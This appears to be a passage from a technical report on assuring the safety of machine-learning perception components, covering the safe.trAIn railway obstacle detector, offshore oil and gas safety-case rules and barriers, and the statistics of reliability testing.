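AMLAS, by contrast, starts from safety requirements and does not assume any particular weakness of machine learning. Starting from known weaknesses gives developers more specific guidance, but the argument is only as complete as the list. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) acknowledges that such lists may be incomplete and recommends extending them for each application. It also reports the project's progress on each concern.

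| Concerns | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the operational design domain | A defined process that produces several kinds of evidence | Method available |
| Poor planning of performance requirements, insufficient documentation, untrustworthy data sources, poor understanding of the data, poor model design | Reviews and documents | Methods available |
| Too little transparency for the people affected | Records of development and data, a user manual | Method available |
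| Biased data, inaccurate labels, insufficient representation, poor splitting of data between training and testing | Checks on the data, some of them automatic | Methods available |
| Overfitting or underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Training curves, performance analysis, robustness tests, explanations of the model's outputs | Methods available |
| Hardware problems | Tests on the hardware that the train will use, including response time | Method available |
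| Integration problems | Established practices for safety-critical software | Method available |
| Problems with data in operation | Trials on test tracks, or in normal service without control of the train | Method available |
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Comparison of the model on both | Not demonstrated |
| Unreliability in corner cases | Identification of such cases, tests on them, detection of unfamiliar inputs | Not demonstrated |
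| Uncertainty | Evidence that developers have reduced it, and monitoring in service | Not addressed |
| Data drift, meaning changes in the inputs over time | Monitoring in service | Methods exist, but the project did not apply them |
| Concept drift, meaning changes in what counts as the right answer | None | Judged irrelevant |

The table shows methods for 17 of the 22 concerns, but the evidence those methods produce may still be unfavourable.

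### From a concern to a threshold

Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the method on the track detector, which decides whether each pixel belongs to the track. Developers first divide a concern into goals for their application. For each goal, they write a "verifiable requirement", a statement that evidence can show to be true or false. They then measure and correct repeatedly until every requirement holds.

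Inaccurate labels are the simplest example. One annotator might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed. The first goal is therefore a sound labelling process, which requires written guidelines and a test of whether annotators know them. The second goal is to check the labels and measure how much errors affect the model. People must review more than x per cent of the labels. The developers also train two models of the same type, one on accurate labels and one on deliberately corrupted labels, and test both on accurate images. The difference in performance must stay below a limit. The third goal is to detect suspicious labels automatically, after which a person corrects them or the team removes them.

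Each of these checks has limits. A reviewer who follows a faulty guideline will approve faulty labels, and these consistent errors do more damage than random ones. Removing suspicious images is also risky, because an unusual scene with a correct label can look like a mistake, and the team might delete the images the model most needs.

A team that uses synthetic data must first show that the model performs about equally well on real and synthetic images. Schnitzer and colleagues do not consider this sufficient, because the result depends heavily on which images the team compares. They also require the activity inside the network to be similar for both kinds of image. If the activity differs strongly, the model may be responding to an artificial feature of the synthetic images.

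To show that the detector is robust, the developers list conditions such as bad weather, difficult light, dust or drops on the lens, sensor noise and partly hidden objects, and the detector must reach a minimum score under each. Real images of these conditions are scarce, so the developers alter existing images, for example by reducing their brightness. They also test for weaknesses that are not on the list. In their risk analysis, they judged deliberate attempts to deceive the model extremely unlikely, so they excluded them.

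The score for all these tests is intersection over union, which is the area that the model and the annotator both marked divided by the area that at least one of them marked. If each marks 10,000 pixels and 9,000 of those pixels are the same, the score is 9,000/11,000, or 0.82.

This is a questionable measure of safety for a train, because distant track fills so little of the picture. Suppose a straight, level track enters the image 10 metres ahead of the camera. The part beyond 300 metres then makes up about one in 900 of the track's pixels. A detector could miss all the track beyond 300 metres and still score 0.999, although a train at 120 km/h needs almost twice that distance to stop. Separate scores for different distances would reveal this failure.

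The published requirements contain no numerical thresholds, only symbols such as ε. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the values to a team of safety, AI and railway experts. They warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because the threshold's effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. The missing values leave a gap in the argument, because no calculation like Pai's for airport signs links safe.trAIn's 1 per cent to a minimum score for the track detector.

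### The concerns that remained open

The project could not show that synthetic images are a sufficient substitute for real ones, and Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that does. This problem may be hard to avoid, because a fair comparison of the model's performance on the two kinds of image requires real and synthetic images of similar scenes. The team uses synthetic images mainly for scenes, such as accidents, for which it has hardly any real images.

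This gap also weakens the case for robustness, a concern that appears to be under control. The robustness tests rely on altered images, and Schnitzer and colleagues note that developers must justify the claim that such images reflect reality.

Corner cases are rare or unusual situations inside the operational design domain, such as a person lying between the rails under a blanket. Developers would need a way to find such cases, evidence that the model handles them, and a reliable detector for scenes unlike anything in the training data. The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with corner cases. They matter a great deal because obstacle detection is needed on only a few unusual occasions among thousands of hours of empty track.

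The prototype estimates each detector's confidence and combines the estimates. Meller and colleagues describe the handling of uncertainty as a core principle of the system's design, while Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address uncertainty. Both accounts can be true, because calculating a confidence value is much easier than proving that it is right. If a system reports 99 per cent confidence that the track is clear, the safety case must show that the track is clear in about 99 of 100 such cases.

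To handle data drift, the train would need a monitor that detects in real time when conditions change or performance falls. Methods for this exist, but the project did not apply them to its obstacle detector.

Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss concept drift, arguing that obstacles will not change much and that people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The argument is convincing about people but less so about other objects, because the operator decides which of those require braking. If the operator changes that decision, the right answer for the same image changes too.

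### What the assessors found

The three inspection companies reviewed the safety concept and found the general approach plausible and understandable, but had reservations because the system was only a prototype. Meller and colleagues describe the review as a framework for a future assessment under EN 50129. The companies were also project partners, so their review is weaker evidence than an outside assessor's approval would be.

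TÜV NORD is nevertheless fairly critical. The prototype did not reach the required range of 600 metres. With the same braking assumptions as before, a range of 300 metres would limit the train to about 85 km/h. The evidence was less mature than for conventional software, and many steps needed more complete and thorough work, especially the proof that safety measures work as the developers claim. The project also did not examine whether its software tools were suitable. This matters more than usual because the training software largely determines what the detector does, and an error in it is hard to notice in the finished model.

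The project had little time to correct these weaknesses. Test data arrived late, and according to Röhrig the final safety case was ready only near the end of the project. The partners tested the prototype with simulated scenes and with recordings from a railway site in Berlin, where they had placed dummies of people and cars. Meller and colleagues call the validation successful, but their report gives no recall figures, so readers cannot tell whether the share of obstacles the prototype missed was close to 1 per cent.

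TÜV NORD also expects assessors to rely more on expert judgement of the particular application and its safety argument when they assess a learned component. For conventional software, they mostly check compliance with rules.

### Other methods and later projects

Researchers at Railenium, a French railway research institute, divide the work into three levels: the whole train, the systems that use machine learning, and the software component. Thomas and Conrad report that the method assigns engineering activities to each level. The middle level is useful because it provides a clear place in the argument to address errors in combining components, such as placing a person in the wrong zone.

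SACRED, a method from the University of York, starts much earlier. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, developed it for a hypothetical GoA 4 light-rail system in Berlin, with support from Siemens Mobility. They object to judging machine learning by its average performance, which can hide consistent failures in rare situations.

SACRED has seven steps:

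1. Turn the idea into a description of the system's surroundings and a critical scenario.
2. Identify hazards, both physical and digital. A tree on the track would be a physical hazard, and a wrong representation of it in the computer would be a digital one.
3. Check the hazards and possible responses with people who operate the railway, for example by interviewing drivers or studying incident reports.
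4. Rank the hazards by importance, and return to step 2 if new ones have appeared.
5. Plan what the train does when it fails to detect or respond to a hazard.
6. Compare the proposed system with available technology.
7. Define the limits within which the train can operate safely.

The third step could provide a count of how often trains on a particular line meet dangerous obstacles, which is missing from the dispute over targets. So far, though, SACRED is an outline. Hunter and colleagues leave the details of the steps to later papers and report no results from the Berlin example.

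A European rail research programme accepted safe.trAIn's general system design as a reference, and the project led to a German specification for describing a train's operational design domain, DIN DKE SPEC 99004. Siemens Mobility also uses this work in AutomatedTrain, a project on moving trains automatically between where they are parked and where they start service.

AutomatedTrain uses no AI for obstacle detection. Another German project, ARTE, is studying GoA 3 operation on a line in Lower Saxony and relies mainly on conventional methods for safety functions. EN 50716's recommendation against machine learning does not apply to conventional detection, but Meller and colleagues consider conventional automation insufficient for detecting obstacles on open lines. Any detector, whether or not it uses machine learning, also needs a justified limit on how many obstacles it may miss.

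## Where does machine learning enter an oil or gas installation's safety case?

An offshore safety case covers the whole installation and the major accidents that could happen there, such as an explosion or a blowout (an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas from a well). For each accident, the operator describes several barriers, which are measures that prevent the accident or limit the harm, such as gas detectors, automatic shutdown valves and evacuation arrangements. A learned component usually appears in the case as part of a barrier, or as something that affects how well a barrier works, and seldom has a case of its own. A railway obstacle detector, by contrast, needs a strong argument of its own, because little else will stop the train if the detector misses a person on an open line.

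Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, explain why the industries differ. They wrote the study at DNV, a Norwegian certification and advisory company, for Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. Aircraft and railway suppliers often have to develop a control function so rigorously that it almost never fails dangerously. Oil companies assume that control functions will sometimes fail, and they rely on an independent barrier to deal with the failure. An oil company can therefore accept weaker evidence for a learned component, but only if that barrier catches the component's errors.

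### British duties

The main British safety-case duties are now in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator of a production platform must normally submit its safety case at least six months before operations start, and cannot operate until the competent authority accepts it. For oil and gas, this authority is HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly. HSE's *Offshore oil and gas* calls it the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

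The case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and chosen suitable measures to control them. Major accidents include fires, explosions, losses of well control and serious structural damage that kill or seriously injure someone, or have significant potential to do so. Any other work accident counts if it kills or seriously injures at least five people, so an accident in which a machine crushes one worker usually does not.

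The operator must also list the installation's safety and environmental-critical elements, which are parts whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. The definition explicitly includes computer programs. A model that closes a valve when it detects a gas leak qualifies because its purpose is to prevent or limit an accident. A model that only advises when to service the valve might also qualify, because bad advice could leave the valve unable to close. The operator has to judge whether that could "contribute substantially" to an accident.

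An independent and competent verifier comments on this list and examines the elements, their designs and work in progress. The verifier cannot assess anything they have been responsible for. Operators normally write a performance standard for each element, stating what the element must do, how reliably and in what conditions. The standard for a gas detector might require an alarm at a given concentration within ten seconds. The standard for a camera with a learned component would also need to specify a detection rate in darkness, rain and steam.

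The verifier must check that each element is suitable and remains "in good repair and condition". This test is awkward to apply to a learned component, whose performance can fall even though its parameters do not wear out, for example when the company changes the colour of its workers' overalls.

HSE considers that Britain's goal-setting law already applies to AI. Companies must assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE plans to publish guidance on this as part of its 2026/27 work.

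### Norway's function-based rules

Norway's function-based regulations set goals, much as British law does, but they do not require a single safety case that the regulator must accept. According to Markussen and colleagues, companies that follow the industry standards named in Havtil's guidelines can normally assume that they comply. A company that chooses another solution must document that it is at least as good.

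The regulations require that no single fault lead to unacceptable consequences. Where a company needs more than one barrier, the barriers must be sufficiently independent of each other. The company must also set verifiable performance requirements for them, which serve much the same purpose as British performance standards.

On 21 May 2025, Havtil explained in a letter to operators, rig owners and onshore plants how these rules apply to AI. Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) introduces no new rules but goes through the existing ones clause by clause:

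- AI that forms part of a barrier must meet the same requirements for reliability, robustness and independence as other technology.
- Fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems must still work independently of other systems if they contain AI.
- Test criteria must cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation.
- Companies must document how they develop and use AI, for example the data, training and testing, even for systems they buy.
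- Users must be able to supervise the system, and its interface must show its limitations and uncertainties.
- A maintenance programme must find and correct failure modes and biases in the model.

The letter makes it hard for a company to claim that the rules do not cover AI. But it sets no numerical targets, such as how many gas leaks a camera may miss.

Havtil also calls for precaution, because it considers AI in many cases not well enough documented or reliable. When a company knows too little about how a solution affects safety, the regulations require it to choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty. This requirement would favour a simple pressure sensor over a model that does the same job.

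### Automatic shutdown and IEC 61511

Safety shutdown systems have some of the strictest requirements of any barrier. The process industry's standard for them is IEC 61511, where they are known as safety instrumented systems. Each has a sensor, a logic unit and a device that the logic unit operates, such as a valve. For example, if the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, the logic unit closes the inlet valve, whatever the normal control system is doing.

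The company works out how much this function must reduce the risk and assigns it a matching safety integrity level. Markussen and colleagues explain that IEC 61511 can focus on the whole system because the components are expected to meet IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety.

They also report two limits from the standards that Havtil's guidelines recommend. If a company has not developed a control function to an integrity level, it must assume the function will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. If a barrier depends on a person to activate it, the company should credit the barrier with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten.

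Suppose a learned controller could overfill a vessel and cause an explosion, which the company will tolerate at most once in 10,000 years. Even if the controller has only one dangerous fault in ten years, the barriers must reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. An operator watching the screens provides a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 100 could come from an independent shutdown function that fails on no more than one demand in 100, which is the weakest end of SIL 2. This calculation does not use the controller's own test results, however good they are.

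Markussen and colleagues do not expect companies to put AI in the shutdown functions themselves in the near future. The software requirements are very strict, and the logic is usually so simple that a company would struggle to justify the extra complexity. In the longer term, they can imagine AI providing an additional way to trigger a safety function that only a person can activate today.

### Errors that trigger no alarm

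Independent barriers work best when a simple measurement reveals the danger. If a learned controller drives the pressure too high, a separate sensor will detect it whatever the cause. Other errors are harder to detect. Markussen and colleagues point out that a model may raise no alarm in a situation absent from its training. Someone then has to notice the problem from other information and activate the barrier in time. An override that runs on the same hardware as the model is not an independent barrier.

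In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, a presentation for Havtil, Bergh describes a drilling scenario in which an AI system is meant to detect and respond to kicks. A kick is an unplanned flow of fluid from the rock into the well, and it can develop into a blowout. The system's training data include too few unusual cases, so it fails to recognise the combination of readings that indicates this kick. No single pressure limit is certain to catch the error, because the warning sign is a combination.

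Operators may not catch a learned controller's errors. Markussen and colleagues cite research showing that people become worse at monitoring a system as it becomes more capable and complex. They argue that operators usually benefit more from understanding the process deeply than from understanding the algorithm. Even experts can miss small deviations, which is dangerous when the safety margin is also small. A company that introduces a learned controller may therefore have to replace a manually activated barrier with an automatic one, which needs more sensors and more advanced logic.

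Because offshore companies rely on barriers, the standards set relatively light requirements for ordinary control software, and few standards cover advisory systems. This is a weakness because companies are likely to introduce AI first where the evidence requirements are lowest.

### Systems that inform, advise or act

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), by Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen of the Norwegian oil company Equinor, proposes a framework for placing AI among an installation's barriers. In this framework, AI can be a technical part of a barrier, for example by shutting down equipment. It can also affect how well other equipment performs, for example by monitoring its condition, or how well people perform a safety-critical task, for example by helping control-room staff diagnose a fault during a flood of alarms.

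The framework focuses attention on a particular barrier on a particular installation, which a laboratory test of the model cannot do. It also covers problems outside the model, such as operators losing skills or unclear responsibility for maintenance. But it does not specify how much evidence each role requires, and Ringstad and colleagues acknowledge that practical tools and methods still need work.

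A system's authority also matters. The table sorts some uses by whether the system informs people, advises them or acts by itself.

| Use | Role | Possible result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Robot or drone that photographs equipment | Informs an inspector | Corrosion or a crack goes unnoticed |
| Underwater robot that steers itself | Acts | Collision, often with little damage |
| Camera that looks for leaks | Informs if it raises an alarm, acts if it triggers a shutdown | A leak grows |
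| Predictive maintenance | Advises when to service equipment | The company postpones necessary work |
| Camera that looks for people near machinery | Informs if it sounds a warning, acts if it stops the machine | The machine hits someone |
| Automated drilling | Acts under human supervision | The system misreads the state of the well |

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the regulator Havtil, report that most of the AI its staff have seen supports human decisions. Their examples include image recognition for corrosion, condition-based maintenance and automated cranes. They know of few systems that run without human surveillance, such as an autonomous robot for underwater inspection.

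*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) lists 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors in Britain, gathered from HSE staff and an anonymous survey. About a quarter involved writing health and safety documents. Computer vision on site cameras made up 10.1 per cent, drone inspections 6.1 per cent and predictive maintenance 3.6 per cent. Some cameras detected spills and leaks, and drones inspected hard-to-reach places such as flare stacks and offshore decks. Because people chose whether to respond, these percentages do not show how common each use is. Nearly a quarter of the computer vision entries gave the type of AI as "don't know", and a company that doesn't know what type of AI its camera uses would struggle to write a safety argument for it.

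Advice can weaken a barrier without anyone touching it. A predictive maintenance system learns from past failures and from measurements such as vibration and temperature. Markussen and colleagues warn that a company may use its predictions to justify less frequent maintenance or testing. For a single shutdown valve with hidden faults that only a test reveals, engineers commonly use this approximation:

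probability of failure on demand ≈ rate of hidden dangerous faults × time between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault arises, on average, halfway between tests. If the valve develops one such fault per 100 years and the crew tests it annually, the probability is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.005, which is within SIL 2. If the company relies on the model and tests every three years, the probability rises to 0.015, which is only SIL 1.

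The model could make up for the difference if it reliably detected faults as they developed. The safety case would then depend on how many faults the model misses. This is hard to measure, because companies have plenty of data from normal operation but little from failures.

### How DNV-RP-0671 links claims to evidence

Havtil's guidelines suggest DNV-RP-A203 as a method for qualifying new technology, but DNV wrote it mainly for physical components. DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), also called DNV-RP-0671, is a 73-page framework for systems that contain AI. It is not specific to oil and gas. DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes its four steps:

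1. Describe the system, the interests of the people it affects and the initial claims about it.
2. Plan how to support each claim, with most effort where the uncertainty and possible harm are greatest.
3. Gather evidence from tests, simulations and monitoring.
4. Evaluate whether the evidence justifies enough confidence, and change the system if it does not.

DNV gives the example of an autonomous ship with a camera system that detects obstacles. The top claim, that the ship can navigate safely when visibility drops, rests on two smaller claims, that the vision model can handle reduced visibility and that the navigation system remains robust in those conditions. Testing the model in fog supports only the first of these smaller claims, so the company also needs evidence about the ship as a whole.

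In the DNV presentation *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, Hafver (2025) draws the argument as a tree of claims, strategies and evidence, much like Goal Structuring Notation.

The method is more distinctive in how it divides work between companies. Each company produces an assurance module for its own part, and "assurance contracts" keep the modules consistent. For example, a camera supplier might claim that its model detects people at a certain level of lighting, and the rig owner would then commit to providing that lighting. A contract could also require the supplier to report every change to the model, since Lootz and colleagues have seen suppliers change a system without always telling the buyer.

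DNV-RP-0671 sets requirements for the assurance process, but the company still has to justify the target for its own system. DNV also sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in companies adopting the method.

### A camera that stops drilling machinery

The following example is hypothetical, but Chambers and colleagues report similar systems on land, including cameras that monitor exclusion zones on construction sites and a system that prevents a refuse lorry's bin lift from operating while a worker is in the danger zone.

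A drilling rig has a machine that moves heavy steel pipes between a rack and the well. The hazard is that it could crush someone. A gate and a rule keep people out of the area while the machine moves, and the driller watches from a cabin. The company adds a camera with a learned component that stops the machine when it detects a person.

A demand occurs each time someone enters the area while the machine is moving. If this happens 20 times a year and the detector misses 1 per cent of entries, it will miss one person every five years on average. Not every miss leads to an injury, because the driller may stop the machine or the person may step clear.

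With 20 demands a year, the company should use an hourly failure rate instead of a probability of failure on demand. The detector misses 0.2 entries a year (8,760 hours), or about 2.3 per 100,000 hours. SIL 1 allows at most one per 100,000 hours, so the camera does not reach even the lowest integrity level.

The detector can still make the rig safer when added to the gate. If the company removes the gate because it now has a camera, people may enter 500 times a year, and the same detector will miss five of those entries.

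The detector must also react early enough for the machine to stop before it reaches anyone. If the detector takes half a second to confirm a person and the machine takes another second to stop, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time. The camera therefore has to monitor at least 2.4 metres beyond the machine's reach. It cannot protect a worker who steps out from behind a rack one metre away.

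The company needs evidence for several claims:

- **Detection:** The detector finds people who are standing, crouching or partly hidden, under floodlights and in rain or steam. Testers count entries into the area instead of single images, and report each condition separately. They also test with people in the overalls and helmets that the crew wears, because SMIRK's average hid its failures on a construction worker.
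- **Stopping:** The circuit and brakes stop the machine within a second. Engineers can use existing standards for this part.
- **Safe state:** The machine can hold a heavy pipe when it stops suddenly, and the crew can restart it if they need it to control the well. Markussen and colleagues note that for some systems, such as those that keep a floating rig in position, a complete shutdown is not safe.
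- **False alarms:** Needless stops are rare enough that the crew is not tempted to switch the camera off.

The fallback applies when the camera is unusable. If the picture disappears or the lens is too dirty, the machine stops and stays stopped. The crew can then lock the gate, post a lookout and run the machine slowly by hand. But the model can fail to detect a crouching worker in a clear picture without any sign of a fault, so the gate and the rule must also stay in place while the camera appears to be working.

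In Britain, the installation's safety case might not list this camera as a critical element, because an accident that crushes one worker is not normally a major accident. The company would still have to assess the risk under general health and safety law. The camera might become a critical element if a sudden stop could drop a pipe onto equipment that holds back gas. Norway's barrier rules cover accidents more generally, so the camera would have to meet them if the company used it as a barrier.

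### What companies have published

There appears to be no published safety case for a learned component on an offshore installation, whether the component detects people or leaks, guides an inspection robot or schedules maintenance. The DNV, Equinor and HSE studies describe uses, risks and methods, but none presents a complete argument with test results. Companies may have written such cases and kept them confidential.

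Havtil's experience gives some reason for concern. Lootz and colleagues have met developers and managers who did not know that they must qualify new technology before using it. Many say their systems are safe because a person will step in if something goes wrong, but seem unaware of research showing that people monitor automation poorly. Many models are 70, 80 or 90 per cent accurate in testing. If the camera in the example missed 10 per cent of entries, it would miss two people a year.

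These are a regulator's observations, not a systematic survey. Lootz and colleagues have also met developers who know the hazards well and are keen to qualify their systems. Companies have reported no AI incidents to Havtil, but this is weak evidence of safety because the industry has no criteria for reporting them.

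## How much testing would justify trust in a perception component?

The camera on the drilling rig misses 1 per cent of the people who enter the danger area, and safe.trAIn allows its obstacle detector the same miss rate. To support such a figure, a company has to test the detector in enough realistic encounters to rule out a higher miss rate. A few hundred encounters are enough for a 1 per cent rate, but no practical test is long enough to demonstrate the rates that aviation requires for catastrophic failures.

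### Counting encounters without a miss

Suppose a detector misses each obstacle with probability p, and testers run n independent encounters. The chance that it finds every obstacle is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is too high, the testers want this chance to be small, because otherwise a bad detector could pass by luck. They choose the largest chance they will accept, α, and solve (1 − p)ⁿ = α for n:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

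With p = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the result is 298.1, so the testers need 299 encounters. If the detector finds all 299 obstacles, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most 1 per cent. This means that a detector that misses 1 per cent or more would pass the test less than one time in 20. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this detector misses at most 1 per cent.

Detectors that meet the limit often fail this test. One that misses 0.5 per cent of obstacles, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. Developers therefore need a detector much better than the limit requires, or a longer test that allows some misses. With 473 encounters, for example, testers can accept one miss with the same confidence, provided they set this rule in advance. If the developers retrain the model after a miss, they need new encounters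 for the next test.

A detector that always reports an obstacle would pass a test that counts only missed obstacles, so testers have to count false alarms too. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, illustrate the trade-off with simulated software that estimates the ages of shop customers. Staff must check anyone whose estimated age is below a threshold, which the researchers set just high enough to catch all 600 minors in a test. One badly misjudged minor raised the threshold to 26.9 years, and the software then also sent 29 per cent of the adults for a check.

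### From encounters to hours

If a component fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when T ≈ 3/λ. The table applies this formula to 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 22 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 6 years |
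| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 600 years |

Gleirscher and colleagues use a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for freight trains, and aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A railway could run the detector alongside its drivers for six years without letting it control the brakes. But the railway would have to keep the same version of the model throughout, and someone would have to notice every obstacle the detector missed.

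The track would be empty for most of those hours. If each train meets one dangerous obstacle a year, 30 million hours would include about 6,000 such encounters. The railway could learn as much about the detector from 6,000 staged encounters, provided they were like the real ones.

The same effect appears in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. They consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, and assume that each test takes a tenth of a second, far less time than it takes to stage an obstacle on a railway. If the system receives ten inputs a second in service, the expected test time before the first failure is 1.14 million years. If it receives one a month, the time falls to 16 days. They warn that the short times are optimistic, because systems that receive inputs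 less often usually take longer to process each one, and testers have to check the answers.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate the lowest rates

Flight controls receive many inputs a second, so they cannot use this shortcut. Even with 10,000 copies on test, Butler and Finelli would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Correcting errors during testing does not help enough either. Butler and Finelli took one program from an earlier experiment and extrapolated how its failure rate fell as programmers removed errors. The program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years.

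Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer has no other information, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 9 per cent chance of surviving another 10,000. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give the program an even chance of surviving a billion more.

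A developer's good record adds only limited support. Suppose a company has used the same method for ten products and all ten met their targets. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next product will succeed too. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing the target is far too high for flight controls. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure similarity for software.

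According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stand by their main conclusion. They say they never set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers now make very long simulated tests possible, but these tests leave doubt about the test equipment and the procedure that decides whether each answer is right. For a perception component, this means doubt about the simulated images and their labels.

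### Adding evidence from before the test

The usual reply is that assessors rarely start with no evidence. They know how the team developed the component, how earlier versions performed and what smaller tests found. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with test results, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail.

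Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a version in which the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with this statement.

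For a test without failures, the worst case has two parts. If the detector meets the goal, it only just does so. If it doesn't, its failure probability is only just above the required limit b, because a much worse detector would probably have failed during the test. After n successes, the confidence that the detector meets the limit is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If the limit is a 1 per cent miss rate and the goal is 0.1 per cent, the number of successful encounters needed for 95 per cent confidence depends strongly on what the assessor believed before testing.

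| Prior confidence in the 0.1 per cent goal | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 326 |
| 75 per cent | 204 |
| 90 per cent | 83 |

If the assessor is 50 per cent sure before the test, the method requires more encounters than the simple formula's 299. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the 95 per cent in this method is the assessor's confidence in this particular detector. But weak prior evidence does not reduce testing much, and strong prior evidence is hard to find for a learned component. An assessor who claims to be 90 per cent sure before the test should have evidence such as an earlier version's record on the same kind of line.

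The method also requires too much testing to demonstrate very low failure rates. An assessor who is already 75 per cent confident in a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour still needs about 2 billion failure-free hours to become 95 per cent confident in 10⁻⁹. That is a third less than the simple formula requires, but no railway or airline can collect so many hours before putting a system into service.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the worst-case probability that software will keep working without failure. This is closer to what an operator needs to know than a bound on the failure rate.

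### What goes wrong with images

All these calculations count demands, and most of them assume that the demands are independent and typical of service. Images easily break both conditions.

As with Pai's airport signs, all the frames from one approach count as a single encounter. Separate encounters can also be too similar to count as independent. If a team stages 300 encounters in one week with three dummies, the sample size for testing the effect of clothing is closer to three than to 300. If one dummy wears a coat that the detector cannot distinguish from the background, the detector misses about 100 times. If no dummy wears such a coat, the detector may not miss at all, and the team will not learn of the weakness.

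Salako and Zhao examine what happens when an assessor suspects that failures cluster in this way. In their example, confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, but eventually falls if the perfect record continues, because the assessor begins to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the checking procedure misses failures. A few isolated failures can even justify more confidence than none. Confidence need not fall for a very simple system that might contain no faults, such as some nuclear protection software, but nobody expects a learned detector to be perfect. A flawless result over a very large set of images is therefore a good reason to inspect the images and labels.

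The measured miss rate also depends on the mix of test conditions. Suppose a detector misses 0.2 per cent of people by day and 4 per cent at night. If nine tenths of the test encounters are by day, the overall miss rate is 0.58 per cent, which meets a 1 per cent limit. If two fifths of the encounters in service are at night, the overall miss rate in service is 1.72 per cent. The 299-encounter formula still holds when some obstacles are harder to detect than others, but only if testers draw the encounters at random from the mix that occurs in service.

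When safety targets are strict, rare objects can account for most of the risk. A detector might miss only one ordinary obstacle in 10,000 but always miss a particular kind that makes up one obstacle in 1,000. That kind would cause about ten of every 11 misses, yet a random test of 299 encounters would have a 74 per cent chance of not including it. Testers can add more examples of rare obstacles and correct for the changed mix, but only for kinds they have thought of.

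### Weighting each part of the input space

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build the correction for the mix into a reliability model for classifiers. The model divides the possible inputs into cells and calculates:

probability of misclassification = Σ (probability that an input falls in cell i) × (error rate in cell i)

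The following hypothetical example has only three cells.

| Cell | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing, by day | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Person standing, at night | 25% | 0.4% | 0.10% |
| Person crouching, at night | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |
| All | 100% | | 0.67% |

The rarest cell contributes three quarters of the misses, so this is where more tests or better training would help most.

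The actual cells are much smaller, and the method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. The engineers estimate the necessary size from the smallest distance between recorded inputs with different correct answers.
2. Estimate how often each cell occurs in service. A statistical technique called kernel density estimation does this by spreading the weight of each recorded input over its neighbourhood.
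3. Sample inputs within each cell and count the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Add up the weighted error rates and calculate an upper confidence bound from the uncertainty in the estimates.

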